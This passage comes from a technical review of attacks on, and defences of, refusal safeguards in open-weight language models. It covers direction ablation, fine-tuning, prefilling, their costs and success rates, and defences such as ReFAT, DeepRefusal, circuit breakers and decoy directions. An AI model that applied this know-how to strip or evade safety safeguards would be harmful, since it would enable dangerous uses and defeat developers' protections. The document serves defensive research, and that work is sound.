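Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks that need a body or another ability the model lacks. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible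 requests.

Adding these directions still had almost the same effect. At the strengths reported, most of them made all three models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which led the Qwen model to refuse 50% of harmful requests and the Llama model 65%. The wording of the refusals differed more, with one direction producing remarks about not being human and another producing warnings about harm or the law.

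The results of ablation were less uniform. On prompts the models normally refused, removing a direction computed from one general set of safety requests changed only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets changed 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. In another test, ablating a safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

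The ablation results are better evidence about redundancy, since only ablation tests whether refusal depends on a direction. They suggest that different kinds of refusal share a core and that each kind also has parts of its own. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features. Some features recurred across most kinds of refusal, while many others belonged to only one or a few.

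Prakash and colleagues describe refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones, which is redundancy in the full sense. But ablating a single mixed direction still removed most refusals in all three models, so ordinary training doesn't produce enough redundancy to stop ablation.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) attributes the concentration of refusal partly to training examples in which refusals often begin with the same few tokens. When thousands of examples train the model towards the same opening, the resulting changes in its activations point in similar directions. The stable rank, which roughly measures how many directions share the total change, is then low. It is close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all the change, and 10 if ten directions share it equally. If this account is right, developers can reduce the concentration by writing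 more varied refusals.

### The argument in four premises

The case against localized safeguards in open-weight models rests on four premises:

1. The attacker holds the whole safeguard.
2. The model still has the dangerous ability.
3. The attacker can separate the safeguard from that ability.
4. Finding the safeguard costs far less than building the ability.

If all four hold, anyone who wants the ability can get it easily, and someone will eventually remove the safeguard. Many people are motivated to do so. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

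Dimensions, layers and numbers of weights aren't part of the argument's premises, but they affect whether the fourth premise holds, because a safeguard concentrated in one place is easier to find. A distributed safeguard can still fail if an attacker can remove it without finding it, for example by fine-tuning. To avoid the argument's conclusion, a defence has to make at least one premise false.

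### What the attacker holds and what the model knows

The first premise is true by definition for an ordinary open-weight release, because the download contains everything needed to run the model. It does not hold for a partial release such as a split deployment, where the developer keeps some layers on its own server and the user's computer has to query that server for every token.

The withheld part must be one that the ability depends on. If the server only decided whether to refuse, an attacker could run the rest of the model without it. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily rebuild small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody yet knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share withheld. This defence also relies on making the release less open, since a split model is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

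The second premise holds for most models whose only safeguard is refusal training, because that training leaves their knowledge largely in place. Developers can make the premise false by removing the knowledge through unlearning, which tries to erase what a model has learned, or by preventing the model from acquiring it through data filtering, which keeps hazardous text out of the training data.

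A model that scores low after unlearning may still have the knowledge. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested a Llama 3.1 model treated with an unlearning method called ELM. It scored 0.20 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. After 20 steps of fine-tuning, it scored 0.67. A model is unlikely to learn that much biology in 20 steps, so the unlearning had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it.

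Filtering training data more plausibly makes the premise false, at least for whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues find the evidence weaker for niche topics, and filtering doesn't produce durable refusal. They also describe a model trained without text on biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An attacker cares about what the model can do with whatever documents and tools they can add to it.

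### Separating refusal from ability

The ablation and rank experiments support the third premise, since both removed most refusals with little or no measured loss of ability. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* is the main evidence against it.

That 2025 study found no part of weight space or activation space that served safety alone. The parts that strongly affected behaviour amplified both useful and harmful behaviour, and useful and harmful prompts activated overlapping regions. The study concludes that safety is deeply entangled with general learning.

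This is a problem for defences that try to protect a special "safety subspace", but less of a problem for an attacker. Difference-in-means requires only that two groups of activations have different averages, which is possible even when the groups overlap a great deal. The attacker also doesn't have to isolate everything related to safety, only remove enough of it to stop refusals, and the losses measured after ablation are small.

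To make the third premise false, a defence would have to entangle refusal with ability, so that removing one damages the other. Wei and colleagues recommend work in this direction. But the model must still answer harmless requests well, and when it does, it uses its abilities without refusing. A working state with no refusal therefore already exists inside the model, and an attacker wants the model to be in that state when it handles harmful requests.

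Entanglement could still work if dangerous tasks required sufficiently different abilities from harmless ones. That seems more plausible for a narrow weapons skill than for general chemistry or programming. A defence can also fail by tying refusal to a signal the model doesn't need in order to answer. HARC, which Chua and colleagues propose, trains a model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together. This helps against jailbreak prompts, the only attacks they consider. But a model can answer a harmful request without detecting the harm, so an attacker could remove both signals and might lose little of the model's ability.

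### Finding the safeguard

The fourth premise is about the cost of finding the safeguard relative to the cost of building the ability. The gap is large for ordinary refusal training. Ablating refusal in a 70-billion-weight model costs less than $5, while training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour.

A defender can try to make this premise false, for example by arranging the activations so that the difference between the averages points in a useless direction. Such a defence might not stop the optimised search of Wollschläger and colleagues, which scores a direction by how ablating it changes the model's replies. The search does need example answers as targets. Wollschläger and colleagues produced theirs by ablating the difference-in-means direction, but they note that any effective attack would do.

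A hidden safeguard also has to withstand fine-tuning, which doesn't require the attacker to estimate a direction. Hiding the safeguard makes it harder to remove only if every other way of removing it is also hard.

### Whether a safeguard can be absolute

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out two standards for a model that is meant to resist harmful training. Let h(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of an attacker's fine-tuning, and φ the most harm the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires

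h(t) ≤ φ for every t

so that no amount of training is enough. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.

No safeguard that consists only of the released weights can meet the strong standard against every attacker. Someone with full internal access can change any of the weights, and in the extreme case can overwrite them all and train a new model from scratch. Removing a safeguard therefore never has to take more resources than building an equivalent model without one. The study excludes this case by assuming that the attacker lacks the resources to train a model from scratch. It suggests cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorised changes to the weights as a route to strong resistance, but these work by withholding full access.

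The same framework includes an optional condition called trainability, which means that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Without it, people would have legitimate reasons to undo the defence. But trainability makes strong resistance harder to achieve, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning differ only in their training examples.

Rosati and colleagues proved a more specific limit, on defences that work by slowing training down. Fine-tuning reduces a model's error in small steps. Where the error changes sharply, the steps have to be smaller, so the attacker needs more of them. A defender can increase this sharpness without changing the model's answers. But an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training, using extra resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of methods, including their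 own, but not every defence.

The newest defences also fit Casper and colleagues' view that developers can make tampering harder but not impossible. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents BECON, a method that made a model more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model still became more harmful when the attacker trained for longer or with larger steps, and the paper concludes that BECON slows the attack but does not prevent it.

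### What cost would matter

According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper-resistant training has withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning in independent tests, though defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They estimate that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

The number of steps an attack needs also depends on how the attacker trains. Rosati and colleagues tried to restore the hazardous-biology knowledge of a model defended with the tamper-resistant training method TAR. With the smallest step size they tried, the model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.31 after 510 steps. With the largest, it reached 0.62 after about 66 steps. A defender who tested only the smallest step size would have greatly overestimated how many steps an attacker needs.

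*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, assumes that an attacker won't spend a significant share of the model's pre-training cost. This is a sensible upper limit, but the paper's example of a reasonable budget is 500 steps. A $50 run would cost about 1/80,000 of the $4 million estimated above for training gpt-oss. Most attackers worth worrying about could afford far more than $50 but far less than $4 million.

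Suppose 5,000 steps cost $50, or one cent each. A safeguard would have to withstand 100 million steps to cost an attacker $1 million. One that withstood a thousand times as many steps as today's best defences would cost an attacker only several thousand dollars, which would deter some hobbyists but not a well-funded group.

A safeguard has to withstand the best-funded person willing to share a stripped model, because anyone can then copy it. If another open-weight model of similar ability has weaker safeguards, attackers can also switch to that one, so making the first model more expensive to strip achieves little.

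For fine-tuning, the need for suitable examples may be harder to avoid than the need for computing power, because examples of a rare and dangerous skill may be difficult to find or write. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is a meaningful obstacle. Ablation avoids the problem because it needs only requests, not example answers.

If removing a safeguard makes a model worse at the dangerous task, every copy of the stripped model is worse too, even though the safeguard only has to be removed once. An attacker can try to repair the damage with more training, but that takes extra work. A defence that makes tampering damage the model's abilities could therefore matter more than one that adds a few thousand steps to the attack, provided the model works well until someone tampers with it.

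Safeguards that take only a little effort to remove still have some value against accidents. Rosati and colleagues distinguish deliberate attackers from users who weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. If a user fine-tunes a model on a few hundred harmless examples, a safeguard that withstands several hundred training steps may survive.

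## Training refusal to survive the loss of its direction

Several defences retrain a model to go on refusing after an attacker has ablated its refusal direction.

A model that still refuses after ablation may have a safeguard that is localized elsewhere. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and it refuses whenever the first exceeds 3. Its developer then retrains it to refuse whenever the second exceeds 3 instead. Ablating the first number no longer affects refusal, but ablating the second would stop every refusal, so the safeguard has moved but is just as localized. A gradual decline in refusal as several directions are removed together would be better evidence of a distributed safeguard. Most of the original tests below show only that removing one estimated direction no longer stops the model from refusing.

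### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and alike. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspect that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction, much as *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* later argued. Their defence, extended refusal, was built to stop ablation and changes only the training examples. They had GPT-4o write a reply to each of 4,289 harmful requests, with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three models on these replies and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The objective is the usual one for fine-tuning, to make each example reply y more probable given its request x:

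loss = −log P(y | x)

To test the result, they computed new candidate directions on each retrained model and ablated them one at a time. Among the directions that left at least 70% of replies coherent, they report results for the one that reduced refusal most. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after | Coherent replies after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
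|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

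Refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9 in the retrained ones. Some of the surviving refusals may be incoherent replies that the grading model counted as safe. But even if it counted every incoherent reply from the Llama model as a refusal, about 82% of that model's replies would still be genuine refusals.

Ablation also did more damage to two of the retrained models, lowering their MMLU scores by about five points. Defenders want this kind of loss, but the 3-billion-weight Qwen model lost only half a point, so the effect isn't dependable.

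Extended refusals spread refusal over more tokens by design, but it is less clear whether they also spread it over more directions. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. In the smallest Qwen model, ablation cut this distance from 76 to 47 in the original version but only from 75 to 65 in the retrained one. They interpret this as evidence that refusal now occupies several dimensions. But the original model stopped refusing almost entirely while keeping 62% of its distance, so the distance doesn't reliably indicate whether a model will refuse. The main test also ablated directions only one at a time, so it doesn't show how many an attacker would have to remove together.

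### Practising without the direction

A more direct approach is to ablate the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They built it mainly to stop jailbreak prompts, and used ablation to imitate those prompts with little compute.

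ReFAT is a form of adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns. In general terms, the developer looks for weights θ that keep the model safe under the worst disturbance δ of its activations h:

maximise over θ: [ minimum over δ of safety(h + δ) ]

Finding the worst δ for every example takes a lot of compute. One earlier method, R2D2, needed about 2,566 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning. ReFAT skips the search and uses removal of the refusal direction as δ.

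To justify the shortcut, Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of jailbreak prompt. All four shifted the model's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and the attacks mostly failed when the researchers restored the original component along that direction. They also compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors. When taken from the last few layers, it was close to the most damaging. This second result is weaker evidence, because a random vector in a space of several thousand dimensions rarely aligns with a direction that matters. Doing more damage than random vectors therefore doesn't show that the refusal direction is near the true worst case.

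During training, ReFAT removes the direction from harmful requests half the time:

loss = −½ log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(answer | harmless request)

The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This requires about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning.

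Ablation succeeded on 53% of harmful requests against the original Llama 3 8B and on 10% after ReFAT. The rate fell from 86% to 21% for Mistral 7B and from 93% to 19% for Gemma 7B. Training on the same refusals without removing the direction only lowered the rates to 51%, 70% and 44%. MMLU scores changed by less than one point. Under ablation, the ReFAT version of Llama often opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused.

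ReFAT is meant to make a model recognise harm from more than its most prominent signal, which would spread refusal over several directions. The test used a separate direction at each layer and reset the component along it to its average for harmless requests, as Marshall and colleagues recommend. This is harder to withstand than removing the same direction at every layer, but it still covers only one direction per layer, so a model that had come to rely on a second direction would pass.

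Several of the jailbreak prompts that still worked after ReFAT led the model to answer in Italian or in slang, whereas Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions. They recommend using more varied requests.

### Removing the direction at random

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, propose, makes the loss of the direction unpredictable. It was built to stop both ablation and prefilling, as well as jailbreak prompts that it never meets in training. They compute one refusal direction r̂ before training and keep it fixed. During fine-tuning they ablate it at random places:

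h′ = h − Q × M × (r̂ · h) r̂

Training draws Q once for each layer and M once for each token within the layer. Each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. At the preferred setting of p = 0.5, training removes the direction from about a quarter of all positions, and the model has to refuse using what remains. Some training examples also begin with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must refuse.

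These two parts of the training guard against different attacks. When Xie and colleagues left out the harmful openings, prefilling succeeded 84% of the time against Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.4% for the full method, but ablation attacks still failed. The harmful openings thus spread refusal over the tokens of the reply. If the training also spreads refusal over layers and directions, random ablation is the part that does so.

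Their most informative experiment varied p. They attacked each version of Llama 3 8B with the refusal direction computed on the original model and with one recomputed on the defended model. They also counted refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Probability p | Attack success, old direction | Attack success, new direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
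| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model had learned to refuse without the old direction, but it depended on a new one that was almost as easy to remove. A developer who tested only the old direction would have concluded that the defence worked. At p = 0.5, removing the new direction no longer disabled refusal either, though the model refused more harmless requests.

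The improvement didn't fully carry over to every model. At p = 0.5, ablating a newly computed direction never succeeded against Gemma 7B. Against Llama 2 7B it still succeeded 37% of the time, although ablating the old direction never did. Xie and colleagues didn't report a newly computed direction for Mistral.

On Llama 3 8B they also tried three other ways of finding a direction. Two came from Wollschläger and colleagues' work on cones and independent directions, and the third used a classifier's boundary between harmful and harmless requests. None succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. This is the best evidence from the original tests that a defence can protect against more than the estimate of the direction used in training, although it covers only one model.

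DeepRefusal and ReFAT differ on how to choose the refusal direction. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it during training, as Yu and colleagues had, ablation still succeeded 76% of the time, which they attributed to unstable estimates. Yet Yu and colleagues got good results by recomputing it on the same Llama model, so whether recomputing works probably depends on training details that neither experiment isolates. The two studies' success rates also aren't directly comparable, since ablating the direction in the undefended Llama 3 8B succeeded 53% of the time in one and 93% in the other.

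The full method barely changed Llama 3 8B's MMLU score but lowered its open-ended conversation score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

### Training against the most damaging layer

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* introduces abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, as an addition to defences against fine-tuning, which ablation can bypass. At each training step, ART ablates every layer in turn and keeps the version that has become most likely to produce harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely even after that ablation:

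loss = −log(E_harmful + ε) + E_acceptable

Here E_harmful is the ablated model's prediction error on harmful answers, E_acceptable is the unablated model's error on acceptable replies, and ε is a small constant. The formula omits the relative weights of the two terms. The first term falls as the error on harmful answers rises, so ART makes the ablated model worse at writing harmful answers rather than teaching it to refuse. This makes ART closer to unlearning than ReFAT or DeepRefusal are.

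Kuo and colleagues summarise ART's benefit as a 10% to 20% reduction in attack success. Against ablation alone, adding ART to two existing defences lowered success by 16 to 21 percentage points. The drop was larger when ART was the only defence, from 93% to 49% on a 1-billion-weight Gemma model and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. With ART, the Gemma model also refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

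ART targets whichever layer is weakest at each step, which should make the model less dependent on any one layer. The test gives only limited support for this. Ordinary ablation remained a practical attack, still succeeding more than half the time in five of the six protected models.

### Disrupting harmful activations

Three other methods were built mainly to stop jailbreaks, including kinds their developers hadn't seen. All three work on the activations that lead to a harmful answer.

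Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reason that countless prompts can draw out the same harmful answer, but that the model has to pass through similar activations to write it. If training disrupts those activations, it shouldn't matter which prompt an attacker finds. Their method, representation rerouting, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

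loss = a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖g − g′‖

The vectors h and h′ are the original and new activations on harmful text, and g and g′ are the same for text the model should handle as before. The first term pushes h′ towards a right angle with h. For example, if h is (3, 4) and h′ is (4, −3), their cosine similarity is zero and they incur no loss. The second term keeps g′ close to g. The weight b grows during training while a shrinks.

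The average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B fell from 38% to 4%, while scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. The success rate fell from 85% to 3% for prefilling, and from 91% to 9% for an attack that steered activations away from refusal. The model refused 6.2% of ordinary requests from real conversations, up from 2.2%. The protection was weaker for kinds of harm that the training text didn't resemble.

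Representation rerouting extends protection past the start of a reply, because harmful text can trigger the disruption after the model has started to comply. Xie and colleagues note that the output then tends to be gibberish instead of a refusal. The steering test covered one vector per layer at a fixed strength, so it doesn't show that the safeguard is spread across many directions. Zou and colleagues had reported a 10% success rate for an attack that optimises the numbers fed into the first layer. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to the attack.

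Latent adversarial training uses the compute-intensive search that ReFAT avoids. Yu and colleagues describe the method as finding the disturbance of the residual stream that makes an undesirable reply most likely, then training the model to behave safely despite it. Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024 to guard against failures that developers had not foreseen. Since the search can pick any direction, one might expect the resulting safeguard to be spread over many directions.

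Tests of a released Llama 3 8B model trained this way, however, suggest that the training gives little protection against ablation. Yu and colleagues found that ablation succeeded 45% of the time, against 53% for the original model, and Xie and colleagues measured 91% against 92.5%. The trained model did resist prefilling completely in Xie and colleagues' test. Ablation may still work because adversarial training usually limits the size of each disturbance, whereas ablation removes the whole component along a direction, however large.

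RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, has the same general aim as representation rerouting but a different loss:

loss = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_unsafe‖ − βS + γKL

The vectors v_safe and v_unsafe measure how far training has moved the activations on safe and unsafe text. The loss falls as v_safe gets smaller and v_unsafe gets larger. S is the average cosine similarity among activations for unsafe requests, and KL measures how much the model's predictions on safe text have changed. α, β and γ set the balance between the terms of the loss.

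Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 34% to 3% on Llama 3 8B and from 61% to 3% on Mistral 7B. When Yousefpour and colleagues forced the Llama model to begin a harmful answer, it continued with random tokens. The eight attacks didn't include ablation, so these averages don't show that refusal survives the loss of its direction.

RepBend changes unsafe activations across many layers, from the 20th to the last, but the term S in its loss rewards the model for giving all unsafe requests similar activations. Yousefpour and colleagues describe the target as a single "refusal-like" direction. They also found that training moved safe and unsafe activations further apart, especially in later layers. Both changes help the model refuse consistently, but they could also make the refusal direction easier to find with difference-in-means.

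### New estimates and cheap attacks

Brugere and colleagues, who propose a rival defence, object that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from other requests, another layer or another token. The protection may hold only for the kind of estimate used in training. They add that extended refusals have been tested only against attacks based on the same difference between averages.

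DeepRefusal's results partly support the objection. The version with p = 0.3 failed in this way, and the full method did too on Llama 2, though to a lesser degree. On Llama 3, however, the full method withstood attacks on directions estimated in several ways, so training against one direction can sometimes protect against others. Developers can't assume this protection and have to test each model for it.

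Attackers can also remove several directions. Brugere and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that defeats representation rerouting, which withstands the removal of a single direction.

People often reply that the easiest attack is also the most common, so stopping it is worthwhile even if a more careful attacker gets through. Kuo and colleagues similarly expect attackers to try ablation and prefilling before fine-tuning. This is plausible, especially since ablation software is freely available, but they don't measure how often people use each attack. Such a defence could still stop many casual users from removing a model's refusals themselves. It does much less to stop them from downloading a copy with the refusals already removed, and the software's developers can add new ways of estimating the refusal direction.

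Another weakness of the reply is that the next-cheapest attack, fine-tuning, can remove refusal from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Even perfect protection against ablation would therefore add less than that to the attacker's costs unless it also made fine-tuning harder, and there is little sign that it does. Xie and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend models relearn harmful behaviour when fine-tuned on unsafe data. ART on its own left fine-tuning's success rate unchanged at about 77%. Combining it with TAR, which is designed to resist fine-tuning, lowered that rate to 43%, but ablation still succeeded 67% of the time.

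## Misleading or starving the attacker's estimate of the direction

In ablation, the attacker estimates a direction from the model's activations and then removes it. Extended refusals, ReFAT and DeepRefusal prepare a model for the removal but leave the estimate largely accurate. Several defences from 2026 target the estimate, so that the attacker removes a direction that refusal doesn't depend on.

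Attackers usually estimate the refusal direction as the difference between two average activations. A defender can add a larger difference unrelated to refusal, as Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) does, or train the model until the averages hardly differ, as INSEP does.

### Decoys at right angles to refusal

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, turn a few of a model's own neurons into decoys. A neuron in the MLP part of a layer measures the residual stream along directions set by its weights, then adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. DDO rewrites those weights so that the neuron measures along the refusal direction r̂ and writes along a decoy direction u, at right angles to r̂. If the neuron's input extends a distance a along r̂, the neuron adds

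decoy = s × βa² × sigmoid(βa) × u

The numbers s and β set the decoy's strength. The sigmoid function rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. When s and β are both 1, a request with a = 1 produces a decoy of length 0.7, and a request with a = 3 produces one of length 8.6. Harmful requests extend further along r̂, so they produce much larger decoys than harmless ones.

The decoys then dominate the attacker's estimate. Suppose activations for harmful requests normally exceed those for harmless ones by 1 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 10 at right angles to it. The attacker measures a difference of (1, 10), which points about 84 degrees away from refusal. Collecting more prompts doesn't correct the error, because the decoy also appears in the activations for the new prompts. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the attacker's supply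 from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind, the attack success rate stayed between 6% and 12%.

On Llama 3 8B, DDO edits one neuron in each of nine layers and leaves the other weights unchanged. The edited neurons are selected because they normally contribute little. It needs 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and one run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

Most of that time goes into choosing the decoy directions. The training objective rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, for keeping its predictions on harmless ones unchanged, and for starting its replies to harmful requests with a word of refusal. Training also simulates the attack. At each step, the software estimates a direction on the current model, ablates it, and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. The table gives the success rate of ordinary ablation on Llama 3 8B when one part of the method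 is removed or changed.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% |
| Random decoys at right angles to refusal | 72.3% |
| No simulated attack during training | 43.2% |
| No reward for refusing in the first word | 41.8% |
| No reward for keeping harmless predictions | 22.4% |
| Decoy added to a neuron's old weights, not replacing them | 16.5% |
| Neurons chosen at random | 15.3% |
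| Full method | 1.8% |

Random decoys achieve little, so it isn't enough for decoys to be orthogonal to the refusal direction. They also have to produce the differences that the attacker will measure. Without the reward for the first word, the model learned to open with agreement and then refuse mid-sentence, which carries the same risk as prefilling.

Decoys that grow in proportion to the refusal signal fail once the attacker estimates a new direction from the defended model. Muhamed and colleagues tried such a decoy, and ablation succeeded 92% of the time. Rotating the refusal direction by 60 degrees did little better, with ablation still succeeding 68% of the time. Suppose a proportional decoy is always ten times the refusal component. Requests with refusal components of 1 and 2 then shift by (1, 10) and (2, 20), which lie on the same line. The attacker's new estimate finds that line,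 and ablating it removes refusal along with the decoy. DDO's decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal component, so the shifts don't all lie on one line.

### Strength against number

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of refusal the attacker's estimate can capture. In simplified form it is

overlap ≤ leftover refusal signal ÷ (decoy strength − other signal)

Overlap is 0 when the directions the attacker removes are at right angles to those that carry refusal, and 1 when the two sets share a direction. The terms on the right describe the measured contrast between harmful and harmless activations. The other signal is everything in that contrast except the decoys, and the leftover refusal signal is the part of the other signal that belongs to refusal. The bound applies only if the decoys are stronger than the other signal.

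With a decoy of strength 10, other signal of 2 and a refusal signal of 1, the overlap is at most

1 ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.125

which puts the attacker's direction at least 83 degrees from refusal.

One decoy gives this guarantee only against an attacker who removes one direction. If the attacker removes two, the second could be refusal itself. A defender can add more decoys, but if the total energy (the sum of the squared strengths) is fixed, each has to be weaker. A decoy of strength 10 uses the same energy as four of strength 5, since 10² = 4 × 5². With four, the bound becomes

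1 ÷ (5 − 2) = 0.33

The bound now covers an attacker who removes up to four directions, but it allows more of refusal to be removed along with them. For a given number of decoy directions, the defender does best by dividing the energy equally, which gives each of k decoys a strength of 10/√k. In this example, the bound exceeds 1 at twelve decoys and no longer guarantees anything.

If added neurons all measure along the same direction, their outputs rise and fall together and act as one decoy. DDO can therefore give each group of neurons a slightly different direction to measure. With four neurons per layer, this reduced the ratio of the strongest decoy signal to the second-strongest from 145 to 15. One decoy still dominated, so the real model was far from the equal division in the theorem.

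The trade-off is less clear in the measurements than in theory. Attacks that removed one direction succeeded 10% of the time with one decoy neuron per layer and 27% with four. Attacks that removed 16 directions succeeded 5% of the time with one neuron and 2% with four. Both changes fit the theory, but the benefit of the extra neurons is small. Another test in the paper showed a much greater weakness, with success rising from 4% when one direction was removed to 39% when 16 were. It therefore remains unclear how much a single decoy protects against an attacker who removes many directions.

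A small overlap does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing, because overlap measures only the angle between two directions. Removing the exact difference between two averages makes them coincide at that layer, which also removes the small part of the difference that belongs to refusal. Refusal then survives only if the model uses other differences between individual requests or later layers compute the refusal signal again. Muhamed and colleagues assume that compliance rises by no more than a fixed multiple of the overlap, so the evidence that models keep refusing comes from their experiments.

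The theorem also assumes that the decoys are exactly orthogonal to everything that carries refusal, whereas DDO keeps them orthogonal to only one estimated direction per layer. If refusal occupies a cone of directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, some decoys could overlap with it. Finally, the theorem covers only a single set of measurements. Its guarantee doesn't carry over to an attacker who removes a direction and measures again, because this changes the contrast.

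### Fitting decoys to a model

The decoys work best at or before the layers that produce refusal, where they can spoil the attacker's estimate of the direction without disturbing refusal. Before any attack, Gemma 2 9B refused 93% of harmful requests with decoys placed earlier than those layers, the same as without decoys, but only 68% with decoys placed among them.

The best way to edit the neurons also depends on the model. Replacing a neuron's old weights produces a stronger decoy than adding to them, but it removes whatever the neuron did before. On GLM-4 9B, ablation succeeded 2% of the time after replacement and 48% after addition. On Mistral 7B the order reversed, with 42% after replacement and 0% after addition. Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts the better choice, so they ran 15 trials of each on every model. With this tuning, they kept the success rate of ordinary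 ablation at or below 8% on all 13 models they tested.

Before any attack, the original Mistral model gave stock refusals to 58% of harmful requests, and the defended version to only 18%. Yet the grading models also counted fewer requests as answered, 6% for the defended version compared with 41% for the original. The defended model may have given many replies that were neither stock refusals nor harmful, so its 0% attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that it refused every time.

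### Aliases and baits

AMRA disguises the refusal signal by moving it to a random direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights that write to the residual stream so that an output y becomes

y′ = y − (r̂ · y) r̂ + (r̂ · y) a

where a is a random vector, the alias. A second edit adjusts the weights that read from the stream, so that later layers respond to the alias approximately as they did to the original signal. Neither edit requires fine-tuning.

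AMRA gave only partial protection. Truong estimated a new direction on each defended model and ablated it, then scored how strongly the model still tended to refuse. Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 before any attack. After ablation, it scored 7.8 with AMRA and 5.7 without it. On Gemma 2 9B, AMRA raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the original 7.1, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56% to 34%. Each of AMRA's edits to the writing weights is linear, which may partly explain the weak result, because a linear change moves the signal to a place where a new measurement can find it.

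*Bait-and-Recover*, by Gao, Xie and colleagues (2026), adds a small set of weights, the bait, that blurs the difference between harmful and harmless activations in one layer. Another set in the next layer brings the stream back close to its original state. An attacker who reads the stream between the two sets gets a poor estimate of the direction, while the rest of the model works with nearly normal activations. The defence repeats this pattern over many layers, and the developer merges the added weights into the model before release.

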